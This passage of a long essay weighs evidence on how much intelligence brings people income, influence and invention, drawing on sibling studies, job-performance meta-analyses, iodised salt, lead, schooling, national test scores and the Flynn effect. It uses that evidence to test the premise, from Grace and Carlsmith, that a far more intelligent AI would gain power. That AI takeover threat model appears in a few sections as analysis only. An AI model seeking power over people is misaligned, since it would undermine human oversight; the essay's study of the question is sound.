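Strenze describes three explanations for these correlations. Intelligence may help people solve the problems they meet at work. Wealthy, educated parents may raise both their children's scores and their children's incomes. Universities and employers may select people for their high scores. Intelligence itself causes success only in the first explanation.

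Parents' status can't fully explain the link between test scores and success, because it predicts income no better than the scores do. Scores also predict success among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes. There is less evidence about whether institutions reward the scores themselves. Strenze found only one published study that tested this directly, by Charles Tittle and Thomas Rotolo in 2000. They reported that scores and income were more closely related in American states that relied more on written tests to decide who could enter an occupation.

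### Brothers and sisters

Comparing siblings controls for most of their family background, including things researchers can't measure. *More than general intelligence*, a study of abilities and occupations, cites three such comparisons as evidence that intelligence has a causal effect on social and economic status.

In 2002 Charles Murray compared American siblings from fairly advantaged homes. Compared with siblings who had average scores, those with an IQ of 120 or more earned roughly a third more, and those below 80 earned less than half as much. In 1995 Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship reanalysed the data behind *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book in which Murray and Richard Herrnstein had argued that intelligence affects success far more than family background does. Scores still predicted success within families, but family background mattered at least as much as IQ. In 2019 Emilie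 Hegelund and colleagues studied about 360,000 Danish men who had brothers. Shared family background accounted for an appreciable part, but not all, of the relationship between scores and success.

Siblings still differ in genes, health and personality, so the one with the higher score may earn more because he is also healthier or more persistent. But errors in the tests make intelligence seem less important than it is, because siblings tend to have similar scores and a few lucky guesses can make up much of the difference between them. An event that changed the intelligence of some children and not others, such as the addition of iodine to salt, would provide better evidence. Even so, the sibling studies make it hard to believe that intelligence has no effect on earnings.

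### The dispute over job performance

Earnings depend partly on whom an employer chooses to reward, so it helps to check whether high scorers actually do better work. For decades, the United States Employment Service compared workers' scores on an ability test with their supervisors' ratings. Employers had not used the scores to choose these workers, so the results can't simply reflect a habit of hiring high scorers.

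In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a widely cited summary that put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, retraced how Hunter arrived at this figure. The average correlation in the original studies, for jobs of medium complexity, was 0.28. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.36. A correction for *range restriction* then raised it to 0.51.

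Range restriction occurs when the people in a study are more alike than the people we want to know about. Height is a huge advantage in becoming a professional basketball player, but it is less useful for predicting who is best on a professional team, because everyone there is tall. Similarly, if employers reject most low scorers, scores will predict performance less well among workers than they would have among applicants. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much scores varied in each group. Hunter assumed that applicants' scores had 1.5 times the standard deviation of workers' scores.

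Sackett and colleagues argue that this can't be right. The employers had chosen workers by interviews and other means, and the highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between ability tests and other selection methods were around 0.5. Even if an employer hired only the best fifth of applicants by such a method, the standard deviation of test scores would fall by less than 10%. To get Hunter's figure, the method would have to correlate with the test at 0.8 or more. Hunter had estimated the spread among applicants by pooling workers from many jobs. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction, added other studies, and arrived at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 40,740 people in studies from this century and gives only 0.22.

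Other researchers think the revision goes too far. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction, that is the question*, reply that a lack of information about applicants doesn't show that their scores varied as little as workers' scores. They cite evidence that the standard deviation of ability scores is typically about 70% as large among workers as among applicants. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* defends the correction, and *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* points out that workers' scores can become less varied even when employers don't use a test, because people move towards jobs that suit them and some leave. Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued in 2006 that earlier estimates were about 25% too low. But Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates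 and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, attribute some of the overestimation to researchers using national figures for the spread of scores instead of figures for local applicants.

Employers care about this dispute because they want to know how well a test will sort their applicants. It matters less for the causal question of how much performance improves when intelligence rises by a given amount. Oh and colleagues note that if an employer selects people directly on their test scores, the correlation between scores and performance falls among those hired, but the improvement in performance per point stays the same.

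In 1990, Hunter, Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated that the standard deviation of workers' output was 19% of the average in simple jobs and 48% in complex ones. If the correlation is 0.31, a worker with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above a colleague with an IQ of 100, produces more by about 2 × 0.31 × 48%, or 30% of average output, in a complex job. With the older figure of 0.51, the difference is 49%. In a simple job, the differences are 12% and 19% respectively. These rough estimates are probably somewhat too high because they are calculated as if the whole correlation were causal. An extra 30% would be valuable to any employer, but it is modest for such a large difference in IQ.

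Supervisors' opinions may also be a poor measure of what people can do. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* describes US Army data in which general ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings from supervisors and fellow soldiers, but at 0.65 with proficiency at general soldiering tasks, both after a correction for range restriction. Some of this gap may arise because proficiency was measured with tests, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. But the gap also suggests that intelligence affects soldiers' proficiency more than it affects their ratings.

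### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Suppose test scores and incomes both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.2. Scores then account for 0.2², or 4%, of the variance in income. This is only a simplified model, because real incomes have a much longer upper tail.

Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, so with a correlation of 0.2 between IQ and income, we expect their income to be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. Incomes still vary widely among people with the same score, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98. The income gap between a random person with an IQ of 130 and one with an IQ of 100 therefore averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.98 × √2, or about 1.39. This means the person with the higher score earns more about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if IQ and income were unrelated.

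The advantage is bigger at very high incomes. People with an IQ of 130 are about 3.6 times as likely as people with an average score to have an income at least three standard deviations above the mean (about 1 in 250, compared with about 1 in 900). But only a small minority of them earn that much, and people whose income is three standard deviations above the mean have an average IQ of only 109.

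Intelligence may therefore help some people get rich even though rich people have ordinary scores, but the ratio of 3.6 doesn't mean that clever people generally become rich.

### Politicians, chief executives and top earners

Sweden used to require nearly all men, at about age 18, to take a military assessment that included a test of cognitive ability. Researchers can link those scores to later records to see how the men who gained power and money had scored long before they had either.

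In 2017 Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with the rest of the population and found that politicians scored higher than average. Members of parliament scored well over half a standard deviation above average, but lower than doctors. Politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, so family background alone does not explain their scores.

Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) used data on more than a million men to study chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, about one standard deviation above average. He was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height, but more than a hundred times as many men in other management jobs had a better combination and never ran a large company.

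Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) studied the wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average, which corresponds to an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. A commenter on Grace's essay about AI risk suggests a higher figure, that most very high earners probably have IQs above 130.

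In the bell-curve example, average scores keep rising with income at every level, so a weak correlation alone would not produce the levelling off found in the studies. Something other than a higher test score seems to get men from the top 5% of earners into the top 1%. It could be family connections, luck, personality or a stronger interest in money. Some of the highest scorers may also have preferred research or medicine to better-paid work. The studies cover only men in one fairly equal country, and the test did not measure political skill or business judgement, which may be the kinds of thinking that matter most for power.

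### Mathematically gifted children

American research on gifted children seems to point the other way. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971, and David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow later took it over. Children of about 12 took the SAT, a university entrance test meant for 17-year-olds. The harder test showed differences between children who would all have scored near the maximum on a test for their own age.

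In 2014 Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics and were by then around 50. Of these, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were senior executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. In another group of 320 people, who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44% had doctorates by age 38, compared with roughly 2% of Americans. Even within the top 1%, the highest-scoring quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter.

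These results count against the popular idea that higher scores stop mattering above some threshold, such as an IQ of 120. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* lists this idea among persistent beliefs about ability tests. The comparison is less well controlled than the sibling studies, because families chose to enter their children, and many of the children then took accelerated courses.

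The results are compatible with the levelling off in Sweden because Lubinski and Benbow looked at how successful high scorers became, while Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at the scores of people who were already successful. People with scores in the top 1 in 10,000 are so rare that even if all of them were in the top 1% of earners, they would make up only 1% of that group and would hardly change its average score.

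Most of the 1,650 gifted children became professors, doctors, lawyers or engineers. A doctorate is evidence of ability and may lead to important work, but it doesn't give its holder much power over other people. A little over 2% of the group became senior executives at major companies.

### Grace's inference

Grace concludes from evidence like this that intelligence is not an overwhelming advantage. She cites estimates that a person with an IQ of 130 earns between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than someone with an average score. These match what the economist Jay Zagorsky found when he analysed an American survey in 2007, though he found no clear relationship between scores and wealth. Grace also says that elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with IQs in the top 2%, is not a major force in the world.

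Mensa's lack of influence is weak evidence about what high scorers can do when they try. People join the club for company and puzzles, and about 160 million people worldwide would qualify.

Grace argues that writers, comedians and songwriters often get rich by displaying their intelligence to an audience, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, get rich less often. If intelligence were so useful for getting things done, she would expect using it to pay at least as well as showing it off. She allows that this may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners. Important exceptions include several of the world's richest people, who started as programmers, though they got rich by owning companies and not from their wages.

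She argues more broadly that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power. She knows of no reason to think that a lead in intelligence must eventually overcome a lead in everything else. The evidence supports her, at least for differences in intelligence of the size found among people.

### Is the human range too narrow?

The usual reply is that people are too similar in intelligence for this evidence to mean much. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes Yudkowsky's view that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If he is right, studies of people could easily miss a very large effect, as in the earlier example of intelligence multiplied by knowledge.

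Brain size gives limited support to this view. In a sample of 46 men that Slate Star Codex cites, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from about 275 to 500. The human range looks wide on this measure, because the men's brains differed by up to 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the 550 between the smallest of them and the largest chimpanzee brain. But size is a poor guide to how much people differ in intelligence. It correlates with test scores at only about 0.2 to 0.3, and a man with a small brain can talk and read a newspaper, which no chimpanzee can do.

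Adjusting for body size introduces another problem. One common index gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees by subtraction (5 against 2), but smaller by ratio (threefold against fivefold). Without a natural scale for intelligence, calling one gap "narrow" compared with another has no clear meaning.

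Grace answers the reply by arguing that people still perform very differently on particular tasks. Chess programs, for example, took decades to get from amateur level to world champion level. The spread is similar in mathematics. More than 600 of the world's best school mathematicians took part in the 2017 International Mathematical Olympiad, but only two fully solved the third problem, and nearly all the others scored nothing on it. Practice accounts for some of these differences, so a wide range of skill doesn't prove an equally wide range of intelligence.

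Slate Star Codex discusses several explanations for why such similar brains perform so differently. One, from Grace, is that every generation acquires new harmful mutations, so people may differ mainly in how many small faults their brains have. Removing a random part from a machine can make it much worse, but that doesn't mean improving it would be easy.

Another explanation is that human brains did not evolve for chess or algebra. Slate Star Codex compares them to a powerful gaming computer that can run only Minecraft. A child who needs a calculator could build one from blocks in the game, but it would be very slow however fast the computer was. If people do abstract reasoning in a similarly roundabout way, small differences in how they do it could have large effects on the results. This would also suggest that a machine built for abstract reasoning could do it far better than people can.

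The reply therefore confuses how much people's brains differ with how much their abilities differ, and only the difference in ability matters to the power premise. The best mathematicians can solve problems that most people couldn't solve in a lifetime, but they do not run countries or dominate the economy. This is evidence that even a very large advantage in abstract reasoning need not bring much power.

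These findings about people are much weaker evidence about a machine that is better than everyone at everything on Carlsmith's list, from science and engineering to persuasion and strategy. Few people excel at all of these, and nobody is far beyond everyone else in general ability. Clever people also have many near-equals. Of the world's eight billion people, about 11 million would score at least three standard deviations above average. If one of them doesn't start a certain company, another may start something similar. The first machine far beyond the human range would have no rivals at its level, so its extra ability might change more than the same advantage does for a person.

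Slate Star Codex draws two opposite lessons from the possibility that the range of human intelligence really is wide. AI systems improving at a steady pace would take a long time to cross it, giving people some warning. But evolution would have produced an enormous increase in intelligence in only a few million years, so intelligence might be easy to increase further. Neither lesson shows how much power an AI system would gain as it crossed the range or moved beyond it.

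### Effects that earnings miss

Earnings can greatly understate a person's effect on other people. An engineer who finds a better train timetable might save 100,000 commuters two minutes each a day, or more than 3,000 hours in total. The engineer might get a small bonus, or nothing. Two health officials on the same public pay scale earn the same even if one plans a vaccination campaign that saves thousands more lives. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and most of the rest went to consumers.

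If intelligence often produces benefits like these, the correlation of 0.20 with income understates its effect on the world. Studies that compare individuals' incomes can't detect these shared benefits, because a timetable that helps everyone equally raises the incomes of the people the engineer is compared with as much as her own. The correlation may also understate the effect on directed control, because the engineer wanted the commuters to save time and made it happen.

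Earnings can also overstate the effect, because in some contests intelligence affects who gets the reward more than how much there is to share. A clever lawyer may win a case that a less clever one would have lost, but the client's gain is the other side's loss. If both sides then hire cleverer lawyers, legal fees go up and the verdicts may be the same as before. Similarly, a high score that gets one applicant into a selective university keeps another out.

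We therefore can't work out the effect on society by adding up the extra income of people with high scores. We would learn more from what happened when a whole population became better at thinking, because the total would then include both the benefits to other people and the losses to rivals.

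## Iodine, lead, schooling and national skill levels

In 1924 the Morton Salt Company, the largest salt producer in the United States, began selling iodised salt nationwide. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones, and an unborn child's brain needs those hormones to develop. Soil and water contained very little iodine in some parts of the country, such as the Great Lakes region, and plenty in others. The new salt was therefore close to a natural experiment, an event that changes something for some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

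Suppose that average test scores rise by 6 points in iodine-poor counties and by 2 points in iodine-rich ones over the same years. Better schools or diets may have raised scores everywhere, so researchers assume the iodine-poor counties would have gained 2 points anyway and attribute the other 4 to iodized salt. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, because clever or ambitious parents did not decide which children got iodine.

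Comparing children who received iodine with children who did not shows only the effect of the iodine. Too little iodine also makes people tired, lead affects self-control as well as thinking, and schools teach knowledge. If the children who received iodine later earn more, greater intelligence is one of several possible reasons.

### Salt

Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, compared American men born before and after iodised salt was introduced. They identified the most deficient areas using the Army's First World War medical records of goitre, a swelling of the neck caused by iodine deficiency. Most of the available Second World War records don't include test scores, so they used the share of recruits sent to the Air Forces instead, because the Army was more likely to send high scorers there. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ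 by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population, or about 3.5 points averaged across the country.

Fifteen points is a very large effect, and the estimate depends on converting military assignments into IQ. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages effective donations, asked whether to believe it. The estimate is at least similar to earlier ones. In 1994, Nico Bleichrodt and Marise Born combined studies of iodine-deficient communities and found that people there scored 13.5 points lower than people elsewhere.

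Iodine seems to help only people who are seriously short of it. Sueppong Gowachirapant and colleagues (2017) gave iodine or a placebo to 832 mildly deficient pregnant women in India and Thailand, and the two groups' children did equally well on intelligence tests at age five or six. Iodised salt repaired damage, so its effects can't show what would happen if healthy people became more intelligent.

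*When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2020) compared people whose mothers could buy iodised salt during pregnancy with slightly older people, in states with high and low iodine deficiency. It estimated that iodised salt raised incomes by 11% and the share of people in the labour force by 0.68 percentage points. Because the paper compared whole states, its estimate leaves out cases where one person took a job from another in the same state.

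The estimates of 15 IQ points and 11% of income describe different people, so they don't show that 15 points of IQ raise income by 11%. The IQ estimate comes from male recruits, while young women accounted for most of the improvement in work and income. Women are also much more likely than men to have thyroid problems, so some of the women may have earned more because they were healthier.

The estimates also changed a lot between drafts. *Salt Iodization and the Enfranchisement of the American Worker* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2014) put the rise in labour force participation at 1.35 percentage points, about twice the published figure. In the 2015 draft by Adhvaryu and colleagues, the rise was 0.6 points, most of the extra jobs were low-skilled, and time in school fell by 0.09 years. We would not expect low-skilled work and less schooling if greater intelligence were the main reason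 for the rise in participation.

Evidence from Switzerland, which also introduced iodised salt in the 1920s, fits that explanation better. Dimitra Politi estimated that the salt accounted for about 10% of a 20-year rise in graduation rates there. She also found that men born after its introduction tended to choose occupations that required more thinking and less physical labour.

### Lead

Between 1973 and 1981, Sweden cut the maximum lead content of petrol by 80%. In *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (2017), Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling followed about 800,000 children from birth into adulthood. They estimated each child's early exposure from samples of moss, which takes in lead only from the air because it has no roots. They compared children born in the same neighbourhood in different years, so lasting differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods could not explain the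 results.

Children who breathed less lead got better grades, were more likely to finish high school and were less likely to have a criminal conviction by age 25. Grönqvist and colleagues estimated that cutting the lead in a child's blood from 10 to 5 micrograms per decilitre raises the chance of finishing high school by 10% and lowers the chance of a conviction for property crime by 3 percentage points. Below roughly 3 to 5 micrograms, further cuts made much less difference.

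The researchers also measured the children's cognitive skill directly and found no significant or consistent change, so these results don't show that cleaner air made the children more intelligent. The children instead became less impulsive, more emotionally stable and more conscientious. In the published version of the study, *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (2020), such traits explain a sizeable share of the effects on crime and education.

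Lead seems to have lowered intelligence in Dunedin, New Zealand. Consultant360's *Childhood lead exposure linked to lower adult IQ* reports that Aaron Reuben of Duke University and his colleagues studied 565 adults who had taken blood tests for lead as children. IQ at age 38 was 1.61 points lower for every extra 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in childhood. Those with more lead in their blood were also more likely to end up in lower-status work than their parents, and the researchers attributed 40% of this link to the decline in IQ.

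In most cities, poor children breathe more lead, so poverty could explain their lower scores. The Dunedin study was not a natural experiment, but it avoids this problem because the correlation between a child's blood lead and the family's social status was −0.01, according to *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits*. The same research linked lead to more symptoms of mental illness and to lower conscientiousness, so lower IQ was probably not the only reason that children exposed to more lead ended up in lower-status work there either.

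The two studies' results may differ because the Dunedin children averaged about 11 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, more than was typical in Sweden. Lead may affect personality at low doses and intelligence mainly at higher ones. The Swedish researchers also had to estimate exposure from local moss instead of testing every child's blood, which would make a small effect on intelligence hard to detect.

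### An extra year of school

In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. They included only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of clever children to stay in school longer.

| What the studies compared | IQ points gained per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with the same early test scores but different amounts of later schooling | 1.2 |
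| People who left school before and after a law raised the leaving age | 2.1 |
| Children of almost the same age on either side of the cut-off for starting school | 5.2 |

Norway's school reform is an example of the second comparison. Between 1955 and 1972, municipalities raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway estimated in 2012 that each extra year of schooling raised men's IQ at about age 19 by 3.7 points.

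These gains probably don't keep adding up. If each year added 5.2 points, 12 years of school would add 62, and an otherwise average person who had never gone to school would have an IQ of 38. The studies in the last row tested children who were still at school, so some of the gain may have faded later.

It is also doubtful that school improves general intelligence. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of tests at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly rather than through *g*, the factor common to all the tests.

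A Swedish study from the same year supports the same conclusion. The army tested 18-year-old men on nearly random dates, so some had spent more days in school than others by the time they were tested. Magnus Carlsson and colleagues found that ten extra school days raised vocabulary and technical knowledge scores by about 1% of a standard deviation but did not improve logic or spatial reasoning scores.

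Nicholas Judd and Rogier Kievit (2025) studied a 1972 reform that raised the school leaving age in England and Wales from 15 to 16. They compared brain scans of people born just before and just after the cut-off and found no difference in brain structure about 45 years later. A scan would miss many of the changes that learning makes, so the extra year could still have affected thinking.

An extra year of school does not always increase earnings. Jörn-Steffen Pischke and Till von Wachter (2008) found that an additional year of compulsory school in West Germany had no effect on wages. They suggested that German pupils had already learned the basic skills employers wanted.

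### Do countries gain more than individuals?

If one person's intelligence often benefits others, as with the engineer's timetable, a country should gain more from higher skills than we would expect from its skilled workers' extra pay.

In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann calculated average scores for 50 countries on international mathematics and science tests taken between 1964 and 2003. They then tested how well these scores predicted growth in income per person from 1960 to 2000, comparing countries with similar initial incomes and years of schooling. Initial income matters because poor countries can grow quickly by copying methods that rich ones already use.

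Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on tests grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. Over 40 years, that would make a country's income 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. Initial income and years of schooling explained 25% of the variation in growth between countries, and adding test scores raised this to 73%.

Individual workers gain far less. In 2015, Hanushek, Woessmann and two colleagues found that workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned about 18% more, on average across 23 countries.

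The economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence brings a larger advantage to nations than to individuals because people benefit from one another's intelligence. In a 2011 paper, he said that an extra 30 IQ points predict wages about 30% higher for an individual but 700% higher for a country. His book *Hive Mind* (2015) gives several reasons. More intelligent people tend to save more, which pays for machines that everyone can use. They may also vote for better economic policies, cooperate better, and be better at work in which one mistake ruins the whole product.

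Work in which one mistake ruins the product can show how the benefits of skill spread. Suppose a product needs ten steps, each done by a different worker. If every worker gets their step right 95% of the time, 60% of the products succeed. If one worker improves to 99%, the share rises only to 62%. If all ten improve to 99%, it rises to 90%, a 50% increase over the original number of successful products. An employer may struggle to tell how much each worker contributed to the increase, so pay may not reflect it.

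Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped students by their scores on a reasoning test. Pairs repeatedly played a game in which each player could gain by cheating, but both did better if they kept cooperating. The groups cooperated at similar levels at first. Over many rounds, the high-scoring groups cooperated increasingly often and made more money, while the low-scoring groups did not.

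Experiments like this make Jones's mechanisms plausible, but nobody has shown that together they come close to explaining the gap between 30% and 700%.

### What else could make high-scoring countries rich?

Good government may raise both incomes and test scores. Korea shows how much government matters. In 1945 it was one country with one population, and the Bank of Korea now estimates that average income in the South is nearly thirty times that in the North. Schooling and nutrition have also diverged since then, but mostly because of the political division. Intelligence can still have a large effect in a well-governed country, but we can't infer the size of that effect from the gap between rich and poor countries.

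Growth may also raise scores. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) pointed out that Hanushek and Woessmann used many test results from the end of the period whose growth they were trying to explain. When Komatsu and Rappleye compared the scores with growth in later years, the relationship was much weaker.

Hanushek and Woessmann tried to deal with reverse causation in several ways, the most convincing of which compared immigrants to the United States. Immigrants who had gone to school in countries with high test scores earned more than those who had gone to school in countries with low scores. Among immigrants from the same countries who had gone to school in the United States, the home country's scores made no clear difference to earnings. This suggests that good schools raise workers' earnings. American institutions can't explain the result, because both groups worked under them. But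 the comparison concerns individuals' pay, so it doesn't show that one person's skills make everyone else richer.

Fifty countries is also a small sample for separating the effects of skills from those of geography, trade, government and history. Several East Asian economies had high scores and grew exceptionally fast. Hanushek and Woessmann still found an effect when they left these economies out, but it was smaller.

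### The trouble with national IQ data

Many studies of national intelligence, including some of Jones's, used figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn collected. In *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen listed IQs for 185 countries but had test results for only 81 of them. They estimated the rest from the scores of neighbouring or similar countries.

Much of the test data was also poor. The anthropologist Rebecca Sear reviewed later versions of the data in 2022 and found that Angola's figure came from 19 people and Eritrea's from children in orphanages, samples that can't represent a country. Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas (2010) found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many studies from sub-Saharan Africa in which people scored higher. Wicherts and his colleagues put the region's average IQ at about 82, compared with Lynn and Vanhanen's figure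 of below 70. They also doubted that the tests measured the same ability in Africa as in Europe, where people were more used to such tests.

Scores can also change quickly. In one rural district of Kenya, Tamara Daley and colleagues found that children in 1998 scored about 26 points higher on a reasoning test than children of the same age had in 1984. A figure from an old sample may therefore be a very poor estimate for a country's present population.

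In 2020 *Psychological Science* retracted a paper by Cory Clark and colleagues on religion, IQ and violence. They had requested the retraction after concluding that the national IQ data were not good enough. The same year, the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use Lynn's data at all. In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported that Elsevier was reviewing papers by Lynn that its journals had published.

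Jones replies that Lynn's figures correlate strongly with results from international school tests. This supports the figures for countries that take part in those tests, but the poorest countries, where Lynn's data are worst, often don't. Hanushek and Woessmann's estimates don't depend on Lynn's figures, so the criticisms don't apply to them.

### A century of rising scores

During the twentieth century, intelligence test scores rose in every country with good records. Psychologists call this the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of 2.8 IQ points a decade between 1909 and 2013.

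A rise of 28 points in a century means that an average person from the beginning of the century would score about 72 by the standards of its end, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. But people at that time ran railways, banks and armies without obvious difficulty.

Young Dutch men's scores on one reasoning test rose by 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. If scores follow a bell curve, the share with an IQ above 150 by the 1952 standard grew from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 44. Flynn argued in 1987 that a fifty-fold increase in such people should have produced a cultural renaissance too obvious to miss, and he found no sign of one.

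Economic growth did not speed up in proportion either. American income per person grew by roughly 2% a year for most of the century. A gain of 28 points is almost two standard deviations, so if Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate applied to it, growth would have been more than 3.5 percentage points a year faster at the end of the century than at the beginning.

The most likely explanation is that people improved more at some of the skills the tests measure than at others. Flynn compared American children's results on different parts of one IQ test between 1947 and 2002.

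| Part of the test | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Similarities | 24 |
| Vocabulary | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 2 |
| General information | 2 |

The similarities questions ask what two things, such as a dog and a rabbit, have in common. A child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that gets full marks is that both are mammals, which comes naturally to anyone who has learned to sort things into scientific categories. Flynn thought that schools, office work and modern life had taught people to think abstractly in this way, and that earlier generations had been just as able to deal with the problems they faced.

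The small gain in arithmetic also explains why growth did not accelerate. Two points are about 0.13 standard deviations, which would add less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth by Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate. That increase would be too small to notice amid the normal year-to-year variation in growth.

If general intelligence had risen, we would expect the largest gains on the tests that measure *g* best. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013) found a moderate tendency for gains to be smaller on those tests, with a correlation of −0.38. Wicherts and colleagues (2004) found that the pattern of gains in several countries did not match what a rise in the underlying abilities would produce.

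Scores have since fallen in some countries. In Norway, they rose among men born up to about 1975 and fell among those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and the fall between brothers in the same families, so immigration and differences in which families have more children can't be the main reasons, and something in people's surroundings must have changed.

Some of the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores was probably a real improvement in thinking. Feyrer and colleagues estimate that iodised salt raised the average IQ in the United States by 3.5 points, equal to a little over a decade of the Flynn effect there. If each IQ point raises income by 1%, as studies of individuals roughly suggest, this would add 3.5% to national income, less than two years of normal growth. By Jones's national figure, it would add about 27%, or twelve years of growth. National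 income data can't show which figure is right, because Americans born in the 1920s started work around the time of the Second World War, which changed the economy too much.

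## Scientific discovery and invention

Discoveries provide more direct evidence than personal or national income, because people's pay leaves out most of the benefit their inventions bring to others, and a country's income depends on much besides invention. If progress depends on exceptional minds, it should slow when they are missing, whereas someone else should soon make the same discovery if progress depends mainly on how many people are working and what they already know.

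### Who becomes an inventor

*The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) linked the military IQ scores of 352,668 Finnish men to patent records and data on their parents. The study used the men's scores for visual and spatial reasoning, which schooling seems to affect least. About 1.3% of the men were inventors, meaning they were named in European patent records. Men with the very highest scores were five to six times as likely to be inventors as men in the middle of the range.

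Clever men often have educated parents, who might help them become inventors in other ways. The researchers therefore compared brothers born at most three years apart. Among these brothers, scoring in the top 5% instead of slightly below average raised the chance of inventing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points in the full sample. The result disappeared among twin brothers, but very few of them were inventors.

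Intelligence was much more closely related to becoming an inventor than to becoming a doctor or lawyer. IQ accounted for 66% of the variation that the statistical model could explain in who became an inventor, but only 8% for doctors and 5% for lawyers. The model explained just 1.7% of all the variation in who became an inventor, but the effect of IQ could still be large, because a rare outcome is hard to predict even when something multiplies its chances. Aghion and colleagues estimate that if every man had scored in the top tenth on IQ, the share who became inventors would have risen from 1.3% to 3.8%, assuming the additional inventors would not have competed for the same research jobs or ideas.

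The results were similar for inventors whose patents other inventors cited most, which matters because many patents are worth very little. A high score raised a man's chance of inventing by more if his father was richer. *Parental Education and Invention*, a later study of 1.45 million Finns by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, used parents' distance from the nearest university to separate the effect of parents' education from other differences between families. It found that having a parent with a master's degree greatly increased the chance of inventing.

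The Finnish data are good evidence that intelligence affects who invents. They can't show how many inventions would not exist without the most intelligent men, because if a company had not hired one engineer, it might have given the same problem to another.

### When scientists disappear

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect academics from German universities. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist Max Born were among them. Some departments lost many of their best researchers and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how well the departments were doing. Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings just as unevenly.

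Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the Nazi dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of universities to compare the importance of scientists with that of buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Many fields now need far more expensive equipment than they did in the 1930s, so the result might be different today.

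In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts when colleagues were forced out. He found no effect on their productivity, even when the lost colleagues were very eminent. The departments apparently declined because they had lost good researchers and did not replace them with equally good ones.

When scientists leave one country, invention may increase in another. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied chemists who fled Germany for the United States. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of German chemists who had stayed in Germany. Much of the increase came from inventors who were new to those fields. The world's science therefore lost less than the German universities did, but the American increase suggests that a few outstanding people can have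 a large effect on what others work on.

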